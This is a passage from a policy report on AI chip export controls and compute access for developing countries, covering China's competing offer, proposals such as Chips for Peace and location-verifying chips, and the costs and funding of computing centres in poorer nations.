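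Wang and Siler-Evans think quality had been the main barrier to using Chinese models, and that many users tried one once it was good enough. They tested three other explanations and doubted all of them. Paid access to Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as access to American ones, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so the difference didn't affect them. American models had once supported more languages, but Chinese models had largely caught up. China's embassies promoted AI cooperation more actively than American embassies did, but few people choose a chatbot because an embassy promotes it.

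Price matters more to businesses and developers, who mostly don't appear in web traffic data. In July 2025, DeepSeek R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $8. At those prices, a start-up in Lagos generating a billion tokens a month would have paid $2,190 a month for R1 instead of $8,000 for GPT-4.1. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, Chinese models processed about 16% of tokens in August 2025, well above their share of web visits. The RAND data also leave out people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so they probably understate Chinese use.

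Later figures suggest that the gains in poorer countries were more than a brief reaction to R1. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It attributed this to free access and promotion through partners such as Huawei, neither of which depends on American chip policy.

A company in Nairobi that downloads Alibaba's Qwen because it is free would probably do so even without US chip controls. It may well run the model on H100s rented from an American cloud provider, in which case the provider earns the rent and Alibaba earns nothing. Counting the company as a customer lost to China would therefore be misleading.

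The controls on China may have indirectly helped poorer countries. Chinese developers with few chips had a strong incentive to make models that need less computing power, and such models also suit users with little money. But competition pushes every developer to cut costs anyway, and the controls seem to be delaying new models from Moonshot and others. Nobody has shown whether the controls have given poorer countries more or fewer good free models.

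### Training, loans and institutions

Besides selling products, China promotes AI training and international cooperation for developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity. That September China promised ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The organization could give developing countries the say in decisions that Kumar says they lack, although it too would have a dominant member, China.

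Wang and Siler-Evans counted embassy announcements about AI cooperation from 2015 to May 2025. They covered joint research, investment, exchanges and conferences:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 401 | 304 |
| Countries addressed, counting repeats | 1,257 | 473 |
| Share addressed to several countries at once | 21.9% | 9.9% |

These are counts of promises rather than results, and a single lecture counts as much as a major agreement. A workshop can teach an official what to ask of a supplier, but it does not give a laboratory any GPU time.

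The physical infrastructure is easier to verify. Lu and Winter-Levy note that Huawei and other Chinese companies helped build Indonesia's telecoms networks and undersea cables, which AI services need regardless of who makes the chips. But Chinese companies have invested less in data centres abroad than at home, and have focused their foreign investment on a few regions such as Southeast Asia.

Finance may be the most valuable part of China's offer. Local operators pay more for financing than American hyperscalers do, and a Chinese state loan that halved the gap Lokshin estimates would save them about 15 cents per GPU-hour. That is twice the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. A country that can import H100s freely but cannot afford them would gain more from such a loan than from the end of American licensing.

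The loans have drawbacks. Lu and Winter-Levy explain that Chinese state banks rarely demand economic reforms but may expect support for China's foreign policy. Many borrowers have struggled to repay, and China may now be lending more cautiously. A data centre that follows Chinese technical standards can also be hard to connect to other suppliers' equipment later.

Dependence on China carries some of the same risks as dependence on the United States. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its companies to assist state intelligence work, so a ministry that worries about the American CLOUD Act has similar reason to worry about a Chinese cloud. China has also used export controls to put pressure on other countries, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Downloaded open-weight models are safer in this respect, but Lu and Winter-Levy warn that they can still carry Chinese censorship. That censorship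 matters more when a model is used to teach history than when it is used to write X-ray reports.

### What a second supplier would change

A Chinese offer can strengthen a country's bargaining position with the United States even if the country never accepts it. In 2025, American officials who favoured large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia saw Huawei's sales efforts there as one more reason to go ahead, according to Advisor Perspectives. Malaysia may have gained some leverage by considering Huawei's 910C chip. This benefit goes mostly to countries that are already attractive customers, since a country like Malawi has no order big enough for either side to compete over.

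The more developing countries can replace American chips with Chinese ones, the less American controls harm them and the less the controls can achieve, but this weakens some security arguments more than others. If Huawei sold chips to a government under an American arms embargo, a US refusal would no longer keep computing power from that government's army, and American officials would know less about how the army used it. The argument that controls limit diversion to China would still hold, because a Huawei chip in Johor does not help anyone smuggle an Nvidia chip into China. Each Ascend chip that Huawei exports is also one fewer for Chinese AI companies, so an American official who worries mainly about China's computing power has less to fear from these exports than one who worries about American influence.

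Huawei could supply the poorest countries without giving up much of its output. Five per cent of its estimated output for 2026 would be 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough to give each of the 25 low-income countries slightly more than 1,700. But Chinese customers are already paying rising prices for everything Huawei can make, so China's government would have to subsidize such sales, and its reasons would be political. A university in Malawi that received the chips would then depend on the Chinese government's continued interest in the country.

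## Proposals to guarantee access in return for safeguards

Universities that rely on American chips or Chinese gifts face a similar risk, since either government can lose interest or change its terms. Several writers therefore want the United States to keep its controls but guarantee other countries access in return for safeguards. Their proposals range from an international agreement with its own inspectors to a few added lines in the Commerce Department's regulations.

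### Chips for Peace

The most ambitious plan comes from a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states willing to follow its rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology and which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members would make three commitments:

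1. They would regulate the most advanced AI systems developed or used on their territory, under common standards aimed only at global catastrophes.
2. The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South.
3. They would act together to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members, through export controls on chips and cloud computing, security standards for model files and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips.

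A country that regulates strictly on its own may lose developers to a laxer one, so members would keep chips away from states that refuse to regulate. Regulation and export controls both burden members, and the shared benefits would compensate them. Members could also share more freely than they do now, because recipients would have accepted the same safety rules. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to the best chips and models.

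The safety rules would place little burden on most developing countries. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, and officials would monitor only the largest users of cloud computing, so a laboratory in Malawi that trains a crop-disease model would not face inspection.

O'Keefe lists five forms that benefit-sharing could take: subsidized use of the leading models, help with adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running models, training and institution-building in the recipient countries, and cash. Recipient countries would choose among these forms. O'Keefe wants them "in the driver's seat" when members write the commitments, and well represented from the start in designing the whole agreement. That would address much of Kumar's complaint that the United States sorts countries without consulting them.

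Enforcement could be harder on poor countries than the rules themselves. A central body would write standards for members to put into their own laws. Its experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. FATF reviews have put Kenya, Nigeria and many other developing countries on a public "grey list" for weak laws or weak enforcement. Two IMF economists estimated in 2021 that a listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A small ministry could similarly fail a chip review because it had too few staff, even if no one had smuggled a chip.

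The value of membership also depends on a country's current access to chips. Kenya can ordinarily buy them without a licence, so it would take on new duties by joining and would want real help in exchange. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which faces a near-ban, would gain a lot from admission alone. But O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and requiring democracy would exclude many of the low-income countries that need licences today.

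He also concedes that the agreement would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. As long as Huawei makes so few chips, the threat of exclusion can still persuade governments to join. That threat also makes their consent less free than it looks, since a government that joins to avoid losing access to chips has little choice.

### What a country keeps if it leaves

O'Keefe warns that badly designed help could be destabilizing. A state might join, collect chips or model files, then leave and use them to build the systems the agreement is meant to prevent. He wants help that strengthens the recipient but does no damage if the recipient defects. He does not propose a design, and how hard it is to create one depends on the kind of help.

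A country benefits most when the chips are shipped to it, because it can then train what it likes, keep patients' records at home and teach its engineers to run a data centre. A country that received 1,000 H100s and then left the agreement could keep using them for years. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3 in about three months, but would take eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling a model. The country could also sell the chips to China, where they would increase a year's supply of smuggled chips by about 0.2%.

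Suppose the same 1,000 chips stay in Frankfurt and the country has a right to use them. If it quits the agreement, it keeps only the models and data it has already downloaded. Those could be the dangerous part, because a government could finish training a harmful model, copy the file and only then break its promises. The provider would therefore have to watch for very large training runs in progress. A recipient that keeps its promises gets the computing power but does not learn to run the hardware.

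Subsidized use of a finished model leaves a defector with the least. It keeps the answers it has received, and with enough of them it could train a weaker imitation, although the provider might notice the volume of requests. The recipient also has the least freedom, since it can change the model only as far as the provider allows. (Help with an open-weight model raises no such problem, because a defector could have downloaded the file anyway.)

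| Form of help | What a defecting recipient keeps | What an honest recipient loses if the donor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | The chips, until they wear out or fall too far behind | New chips, spare parts and software updates |
| Reserved capacity abroad | Models and data already downloaded | All further computing |
| Subsidized use of a model | Past answers, and perhaps a weaker imitation | The model |

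O'Keefe worries mostly that recipients will break their word, but donors can break theirs too, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how fast that can happen. Subsidized models are the safest form of help for the donor but also the easiest to take away. A security official in Washington will therefore prefer them, while a minister in Dhaka who remembers the order will prefer chips.

Delivering chips in instalments would split the risk between donor and recipient. A country due 1,000 chips in four equal yearly deliveries would hold only 250 if it left the agreement after the first, and it would keep those 250 if the donor stopped. Chips also go out of date quickly. A four-year-old chip offers only about a quarter of the performance of a new one at the same price, so a country that wants good hardware in 2030 has a reason to keep its promises in 2027. The prospect of future deliveries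 will not restrain a government that wants one dangerous model soon, but such a government would need far more than 1,000 chips to train a frontier model.

### The atomic agency's record

In 1974 India defected from a nuclear supply arrangement by exploding a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set conditions for nuclear exports without consulting most importers.

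The IAEA itself provides more modest help than supplying reactors. Its technical cooperation programme pays for training, equipment and expert visits, mainly in health, farming, water and nuclear safety. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate tsetse flies from its main island by releasing males sterilised by radiation. By the mid-2020s the programme was supporting about 150 countries and territories a year, some 35 of them among the least developed. Its main fund had a yearly target of €90–100 million, an average of about €630,000 per recipient. That would buy each recipient two AI servers with eight H100 chips apiece.

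O'Keefe thinks such programmes offer a useful precedent, but accepts that some in the Global South feel the programmes have fallen short of their aims. Developing countries have long complained about how members pay for them. Compulsory dues fund inspections, while the assistance fund depends on voluntary pledges, so the help is less certain than the inspections. Governments also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them peaceful nuclear technology, and that the suppliers' group then restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment.

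Donors have had the opposite worry. In 2009 Congress's audit office reported that the programme had given more than $55 million over 11 years to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A chip programme with universal membership would face the same objection. Sudan and Syria are among the low-income countries that chip licensing affects most.

The agency also comes close to guaranteeing supply. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. A member that has honoured its inspection agreement can buy from this reserve if a political dispute cuts off its normal supply. Governments and a private foundation gave about $150 million to set it up. Some developing countries feared at first that rich states would use assured fuel as an excuse to stop them from enriching their own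 uranium.

A compute reserve could work like the uranium reserve. Chips lose value much faster than uranium, so it would make more sense to reserve time in data centres under several governments than to stockpile chips. But a country that draws on the uranium reserve has to pay the market price. On the same terms, a compute reserve would protect a Brazilian ministry from a sudden cut-off but would not help a Malawian one that cannot afford the ordinary supply.

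### Allowances for research and public services

Washington could take a much smaller step without a treaty. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* recommends clear exemptions, under defined safeguards, for academic projects, other non-commercial research and open-source development. It also recommends letting tools for medicine, disaster response and climate science move more freely.

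An H100 bought for climate science can be used for other work too, so an exemption by purpose has to limit who can buy the chips and how many. The Commerce Department could publish a list of universities and public hospitals and let each import, say, 64 H100s without a licence. If 200 Brazilian institutions used the whole allowance, they would receive 12,800 chips. Even if all of these chips reached China, they would equal less than 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025.

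Sixty-four chips would need more than a century to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, so the allowance would do little to help anyone compete to build the most capable AI. Someone could use the chips to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but a gaming card is enough for that. The greater risk is that a front company would call itself an institute, so a published list of eligible institutes would be safer than a general category.

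The Commerce Department could create this exemption on its own authority, but it could also revoke it the same way. The 2025 small-order exemption formally lasted only until November 2026. A new exemption would spare a university in Campinas months of waiting, but nobody could plan a ten-year research programme around it.

### Chips that can prove where they are

Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes tying the size of an allowance to the chip's design. Burga wrote the proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, while the diffusion rule was still on the books. In countries with a high risk of diversion, the yearly licence-free limit would fall from about 1,700 H100s per company to about 200, but chips with approved security features would keep the higher limit.

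The simplest feature is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange took. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds. A cheat can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer.

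A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but it would then stop answering location checks, and investigators would know to look for it. A smuggler could also extract the chip's secret key and use it on a machine in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Burga thinks only a well-equipped state could do this for thousands of chips, since it might have to break into each one separately. The check reveals a chip's location only to within tens or hundreds of miles and transmits none of the user's data.

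Officials would need to make some allowances for poorer countries when they use reply times to check where chips are. Lilongwe is about 1,500 kilometres from Johannesburg, but if traffic between them goes through Europe and the round trip takes 150 milliseconds, a reply to a server in Johannesburg proves only that the chip is within 15,000 kilometres, which includes Beijing. A trusted server in or near Malawi would solve this and is cheap. Power cuts would also stop chips that haven't been diverted from replying, so in Nigeria officials should disregard an hour without a reply but visit the site after a month without one.

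The United States also wants to know who uses the chips. A chip that never leaves Johor can still serve a customer in Shanghai, so the November 2026 rule on large Chinese tenants would have to stay. Burga suggests other features, such as limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would make them less useful for training large models. Burga also suggests operating licences that expire unless someone renews them. These would largely solve the defection problem, because a defector's chips would stop working properly once the licences expired. But they would also remove the main advantage of owning chips, which is that nobody abroad can switch them off.

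The scheme would require chipmakers to build the features and prove that the features resist tampering, and it would require the Commerce Department to certify each model. Burga puts the burden of proof on the companies because the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff. He cites a 2016 rule that freed some sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it strongly enough. The large American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard.

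The proposal would have tightened the 2025 rules. A company in India, Indonesia or the Philippines that bought ordinary chips would have lost most of its allowance, while one in Brazil, which was not on Burga's list of risky destinations, would have kept it. Today the same idea could loosen the rules, because the licence-free limit for a Brazilian or Indonesian company is zero. If Washington let such companies import certified chips freely, it would give up some control over who buys them in return for better information about where they go.

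Congress has been considering a bill that would require a safeguard without offering access in return. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through the legislature in April 2026 according to Chatham House, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized places. Burga thinks a general requirement would be reasonable for location checks, which can use functions already on advanced chips, but premature for features that still need years of research. A developing country would gain from such a law only if the Commerce Department then treated a chip with a known location as a smaller risk.

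### Notice before a cut-off

Woodward and Rogoyski, who analysed the June 2026 order, propose guaranteeing access with a notice period. This would give a country time to prepare before losing American compute, but not a permanent right to it. Ninety days would be enough to finish a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, or to move a hospital's records system to another supplier and test it.

A 90-day notice period would weaken security, because anyone misusing a model or a cluster could continue during that time or use it to copy files. The United States could reduce this risk by promising notice only for measures against whole countries and keeping the power to cut off a named user at once. Some emergencies would still call for broader action. Officials would presumably have treated the events of June 2026 as an emergency and used any exception that a guarantee made for emergencies.

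A government order overrides a company's promise, so the US government would have to bind itself. It could replace a regulation with a new one at any time, but Congress could write the notice period into law, as it did for farm exports in 1982, after an embargo on grain for the Soviet Union angered American farmers. A president who restricts farm exports generally has to let through contracts already signed that call for delivery within 270 days, except in a war or declared national emergency.

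Congress passed that law to protect American sellers, but it also benefited foreign buyers. A notice period for compute would probably need similar backing from cloud companies, which lose customers each time the US government shows it can turn off a service.

When giving notice is too dangerous, the government could act immediately and compensate users by paying for replacement computing for a fixed time. At the on-demand price of November 2026, replacing 1,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $8.5 million. That is a trivial sum for the United States, but officials who had to pay it from their own budget might consider more carefully how many users an order needed to affect.

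### The March 2026 draft and the deal with Qatar

American officials have attached conditions to access before, though mostly to get something for the United States. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes even the 2025 tiers as partly a source of leverage for deals between countries.

A more explicit version became public in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring sellers to get American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a faster procedure for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters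 would have needed authorization before applying for a licence, and might have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors.

Buyers placing the largest orders would have had to involve their governments. Republic World (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says the draft raised the possibility of requiring investment in American data centres, or security guarantees, for exports of 200,000 chips or more. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 would also have needed their governments to deal with the US government.

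A thousand GB300s provide more computing power than 2,000 H100s, so the fast procedure would have covered almost any university or national research centre in a developing country. But the draft would have required buyers in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh, who could otherwise buy chips without restriction, to submit a quick application that officials could refuse.

The government sent the draft for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. An official said that it had only ever been a draft and that the discussions were preliminary. The November 2026 rule singled out five countries instead of covering the world.

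Agreements with individual countries still trade chips for investment and security promises. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), published on 23 November, says the department will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. American companies will run 200,000 of them in data centres in Qatar, and the other 100,000 will go to QAI, the national AI company. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

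The deal with Qatar is the closest thing to guaranteed access in American practice, since it specifies a quantity, a period and the safeguards expected in return. The announcement ties it to an economic partnership that the two governments agreed in May 2025. They valued the partnership at $1.2 trillion or more, including Qatari investment in the United States. Qatar is a high-income country of about three million people, so the deal allows one advanced chip for every ten residents. No low-income country could afford a comparable agreement, and few lower-middle-income countries could.

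### The programme to export complete AI systems

The United States also has a programme to sell AI abroad, created by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. The Commerce Department approves packages that serve the national interest, and US diplomats then offer them to foreign buyers.

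The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. An American company must lead each consortium, and the Commerce Department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value is American. A package may not include open-weight models from "countries of concern", which include China, so a ministry that already relies on Qwen or Kimi would have to support that model separately. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the hardware or the model, but only for its home country. Consortia may offer training for local workers but don't have to.

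Companies had submitted 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering every layer.

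Approved groups get faster review of their export licences, introductions to foreign governments and priority referrals to federal lenders. The call for proposals states that approval does not guarantee any licence, loan or sale. These privileges also belong to the seller, so a health ministry in Accra that wants one of the packages has no claim on anyone if the licence is late, the lender refuses or the companies decide that Ghana is too small a market.

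In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make some of the same complaints about the programme from the standpoint of American strategy. They argue that officials have named no priority countries and that buyers have had little say in what the packages contain. The first project was in South Korea, a high-income country. They want the Commerce Department and the US Trade and Development Agency to turn a foreign government's needs into a specification, collect competing American bids and let that government choose. Federal lenders would then support the winner with loan guarantees and political risk insurance.

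The size of the packages is another obstacle. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* warned that packages on the scale of a data centre would exclude many customers, and that developing countries may need smaller ones or may not yet know what they want from AI. Support for single deals could help if companies are willing to apply to the US government for orders as small as a few servers for a teaching hospital.

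The programme seems to have produced no agreement with a developing country by early December, though the list of packages was then less than three weeks old. The call for proposals favours markets with proven demand where American involvement could persuade a buyer not to choose a Chinese supplier. These criteria make an agreement with Indonesia or Kenya seem more likely than one with Malawi, where Huawei also has few chips to offer. Winter-Levy and Tawil also warn that the deals that most need government support are the most likely to leave behind a data centre with no viable business.

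### Countries with little to offer

Neither the withdrawn draft nor the export programme would guarantee anything to a country that cannot invest in the United States and matters little to its competition with China. Chips for Peace would treat such a country better on paper, because it obliges the states that gain most to share. But O'Keefe justifies sharing partly as compensation to members for the burdens of regulation, and a country with no advanced AI industry would bear almost none. Its claim would have to rest on his other arguments, that using AI's gains to lift the whole world economy is a moral duty and that a generous American offer would compete with China's.

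Poor countries have something to offer in return for access. A government in Lomé or Maputo can keep smugglers from moving their routes there by sharing customs records and refusing to register front companies. Each route it closes makes the controls elsewhere more effective. An agreement presented as serving global safety also looks more legitimate with a hundred members than with fifteen. But one small country's signature adds little, so these countries would get better terms by negotiating together, for example through the African Union.

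The easiest promise for Washington to make would be to preserve the freedom most of these countries already have to buy chips without a licence. The Commerce Department could commit to leaving small orders licence-free, even from countries it later adds to the list of five, and to giving reasons and several months' notice before it adds a country. This would add little security risk, because officials could still stop a large or suspicious shipment. The guarantee would be weak, since a later rule could undo it, but it would need no treaty or money. The November 2026 rule is still open for comment, so a foreign government or university can ask for such a clause.

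## Proposals to fund computing capacity in poorer countries

Even if small orders were guaranteed to need no licence, Malawi could not afford the chips, so many people who worry about the compute divide also ask for funding. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI called for a global fund to give developing countries models, computing power and training. Wendy Hall, a member of that body, warned that without one the world risked "going down the same route as we did with climate change", according to Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. The obvious funders are the states that restrict chips and the companies that profit from AI.

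### Compensation and aid

Compensation makes up for a loss that someone caused, so the size of the loss sets the amount. If a Brazilian cloud company orders 1,000 H100s and waits six months for a licence, it loses six months of profit. That is about $3.9 million at the rental and ownership costs used earlier, assuming the chips would be busy 70% of the time. The United States would owe that sum because it caused the delay, or the countries that the controls make safer could share the cost. Malawi would receive nothing, because it needs no licence and has lost no chips.

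Development aid depends on what the recipient lacks and what the donor can afford. Malawi would therefore be among the first to receive funding and Brazil among the last. Japan or Amazon could reasonably be donors, even though neither wrote the export rules. Aid would also require much more money than compensation for the delay those rules cause, because donors would have to pay for the whole data centre.

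Governments have compensated third countries for a security policy before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN embargo on Iraq hurt its neighbours and trading partners. The United States organized a group of donors that promised more than $10 billion, mainly to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. The donors chose these countries for their losses and their importance to the coalition against Iraq, and poorer countries that also lost trade received much less.

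Compensation for the chip controls would be hard to calculate, because nobody has estimated how much compute other countries would have without them. Malaysia would also have to subtract the data centres it gained when Chinese companies moved their computing abroad. Rich states also dislike the word "compensation". When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they declared that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. Critics of the controls will probably get more money by asking for aid, though donors can cut aid at any time.

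### The UN's proposed fund

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set out a plan for a Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with countries with unreliable power, little computing capacity and few AI specialists. Most of these are among the least developed countries. Over two to four years, it would help each country acquire a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. The estimated initial cost was $1–3 billion.

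In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of Amazon and Alphabet, which each take in more than $300 billion a year.

No government or company seems to have pledged any of the money. In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal on 23 November, five weeks before Guterres was due to leave office. A related plan for a network of training and research centres has gone further, with nominations from more than 20 countries, including China.

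This is a poor time to raise money through the UN. Guterres warned in January 2026 that the organization risked "imminent financial collapse", and Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, note that rich countries were sharply cutting development aid at the same time. The United States is also wary of UN involvement in AI. In September its representative told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The remark did not rule out American funding, but it makes a contribution to a UN-run fund unlikely.

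Guterres's plan suggests several ways to raise money without relying on aid budgets. One is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require donations on $6 trillion of transactions. The plan's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than twenty years, even though governments made the airline charge compulsory.

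Bonds could make the money available sooner. Donors would sign binding pledges for 10–20 years, investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the fund could spend the proceeds at once. The vaccine alliance Gavi nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds. The plan recommends them for data centres, but they suit vaccines better because a vaccine can protect a child for life. Donors who bought chips this way could still be repaying investors ten years after the chips were scrapped. Long bonds make more sense for buildings, power lines and training.

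### Regional funds and development banks

The largest announced sums are for Africa, where a summit in Kigali resolved in April 2025 to create a $60 billion African AI fund. Three months later, the United Nations cautioned that several such announcements had not clearly identified where the money would come from. It also calculated that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

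The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a more modest plan called AI 10 Billion. UNDP (2026) describes the aim as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years, so the total would include money that governments and private investors put into projects the two organizations help to prepare. They will begin with five countries and want to reach twenty by the end of 2027. In November 2026 the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026).

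Philanthropists have offered less money, but they have committed some of it. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies launched in Paris in February 2025, started with about $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion. It supports open data and tools in the public interest, so most of its money will not go toward chips for poor countries.

| Scheme | Sum sought | Position by late 2026 |
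|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Proposed, with no known pledges |
| African AI fund (Kigali) | $60 billion | Announced in 2025 without clear sources of money |
| AI 10 Billion | $1 billion a year for ten years | Preparing for its first five countries |
| Adesina's fund | $10 billion | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion | About $400 million committed at launch |

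None of the four funds aimed mainly at poorer countries has published a figure for money spent on computing.

Development banks lend for data centres. In 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private companies, agreed to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in countries such as Ethiopia, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Raxio rents out space, power and cooling, and its customers bring their own computers. The loan therefore helps build facilities that could house AI chips, but does not pay for the chips.

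CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* argues that the World Bank and the IMF should make AI infrastructure a core part of what they finance, as earlier lenders did with ports and roads. But loans require borrowers who can repay them. The UN plan accepts that returns in the least prepared countries are often too low to attract private investors, and recommends using grants, domestic revenue or philanthropy there instead. Effoduh and colleagues propose blended finance, in which public or charitable money takes some of the risk so that private investors will join. Blended finance suits a data centre in Nairobi with paying customers better than one in Lilongwe that mostly serves universities.

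### India's public pool

India's government subsidizes access to chips it does not own. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years, including ₹46 billion ($550 million) for computing. Private cloud companies bid to supply chips at a fixed hourly price, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, universities, researchers and public bodies.

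By the end of 2025, India's pool had more than 38,000 chips, nearly four times the original goal of 10,000. Users paid an average of about ₹65 an hour, roughly 70 US cents. The median list price for renting an H100 in November 2026 was $3.92 an hour, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Indian average includes weaker chips and the companies bid before rental prices rose in 2026.

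India's government had selected twelve groups to build Indian AI models, and they could take up much of the pool of subsidized chips. One start-up, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s for six months, about a tenth of the chips. Students who need a single GPU are therefore competing with companies that need thousands for the same subsidy, and the government has to decide how much to reserve for small users.

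Money has not been the only limit. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the whole mission in the financial year 2025–26, then lowered its estimate to ₹8 billion. New programmes often spend slowly, and a global fund working in twenty countries at once would probably be even slower.

India could attract bids because its cloud companies already had commercial customers, so they could buy chips knowing that someone would rent them when the government did not. Malawi has no such market, but a fund could offer the same kind of subsidy and let researchers spend it with cloud companies abroad. A 40% subsidy on a million H100-hours would cost about $1.6 million at the November list price. It would take 163 H100s, in use 70% of the time, to supply that many hours in a year.

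### What a 1,000-chip centre would cost

A shared centre with 1,000 H100s would need 125 servers. The estimate below uses the prices and ownership costs from earlier in this report. It also assumes 25 staff at an average cost of $40,000 a year, chips that are busy 70% of the time, and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 125 servers at $285,000 each | $35.6 million |
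| Networking and storage (18% of the servers' price) | $6.4 million |
| Rented space and maintenance | $20.0 million |
| Electricity | $6.1 million |
| Staff | $5.0 million |
| Total | $73.1 million |

This comes to $2.38 for each hour of GPU work, compared with the $3.92 a cloud company would charge. If the chips are busy only 30% of the time, the cost rises to about $5.30 and renting is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chips are busy about 41% of the time.

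The UN's $3 billion target would pay for 41 such centres if spent on nothing else. One for each of the 25 low-income countries would cost $1.8 billion, leaving $1.2 billion for training, data and the fund's other purposes. A $1 billion fund, the bottom of the original range, could not pay for all 25. For comparison, the US government's 25% share of H200 sales to China would cover the cost of one centre after about 9,700 chips were sold, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

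A low-income country could hardly pay for the centre itself. Malawi's economy produces about $11 billion a year. If it spends 0.3% of that on research, a fairly generous assumption for a low-income country, its research budget for all fields is $33 million. The centre would cost $14.6 million a year, or 44% of that budget.

A smaller centre with 64 chips and a staff of five would cost about $5.4 million over five years, or 3% of the same research budget. Giving one to each low-income country would cost $134 million. The UN plan recommends roughly this approach for the least prepared countries, with a small amount of local compute and rented capacity for larger jobs.

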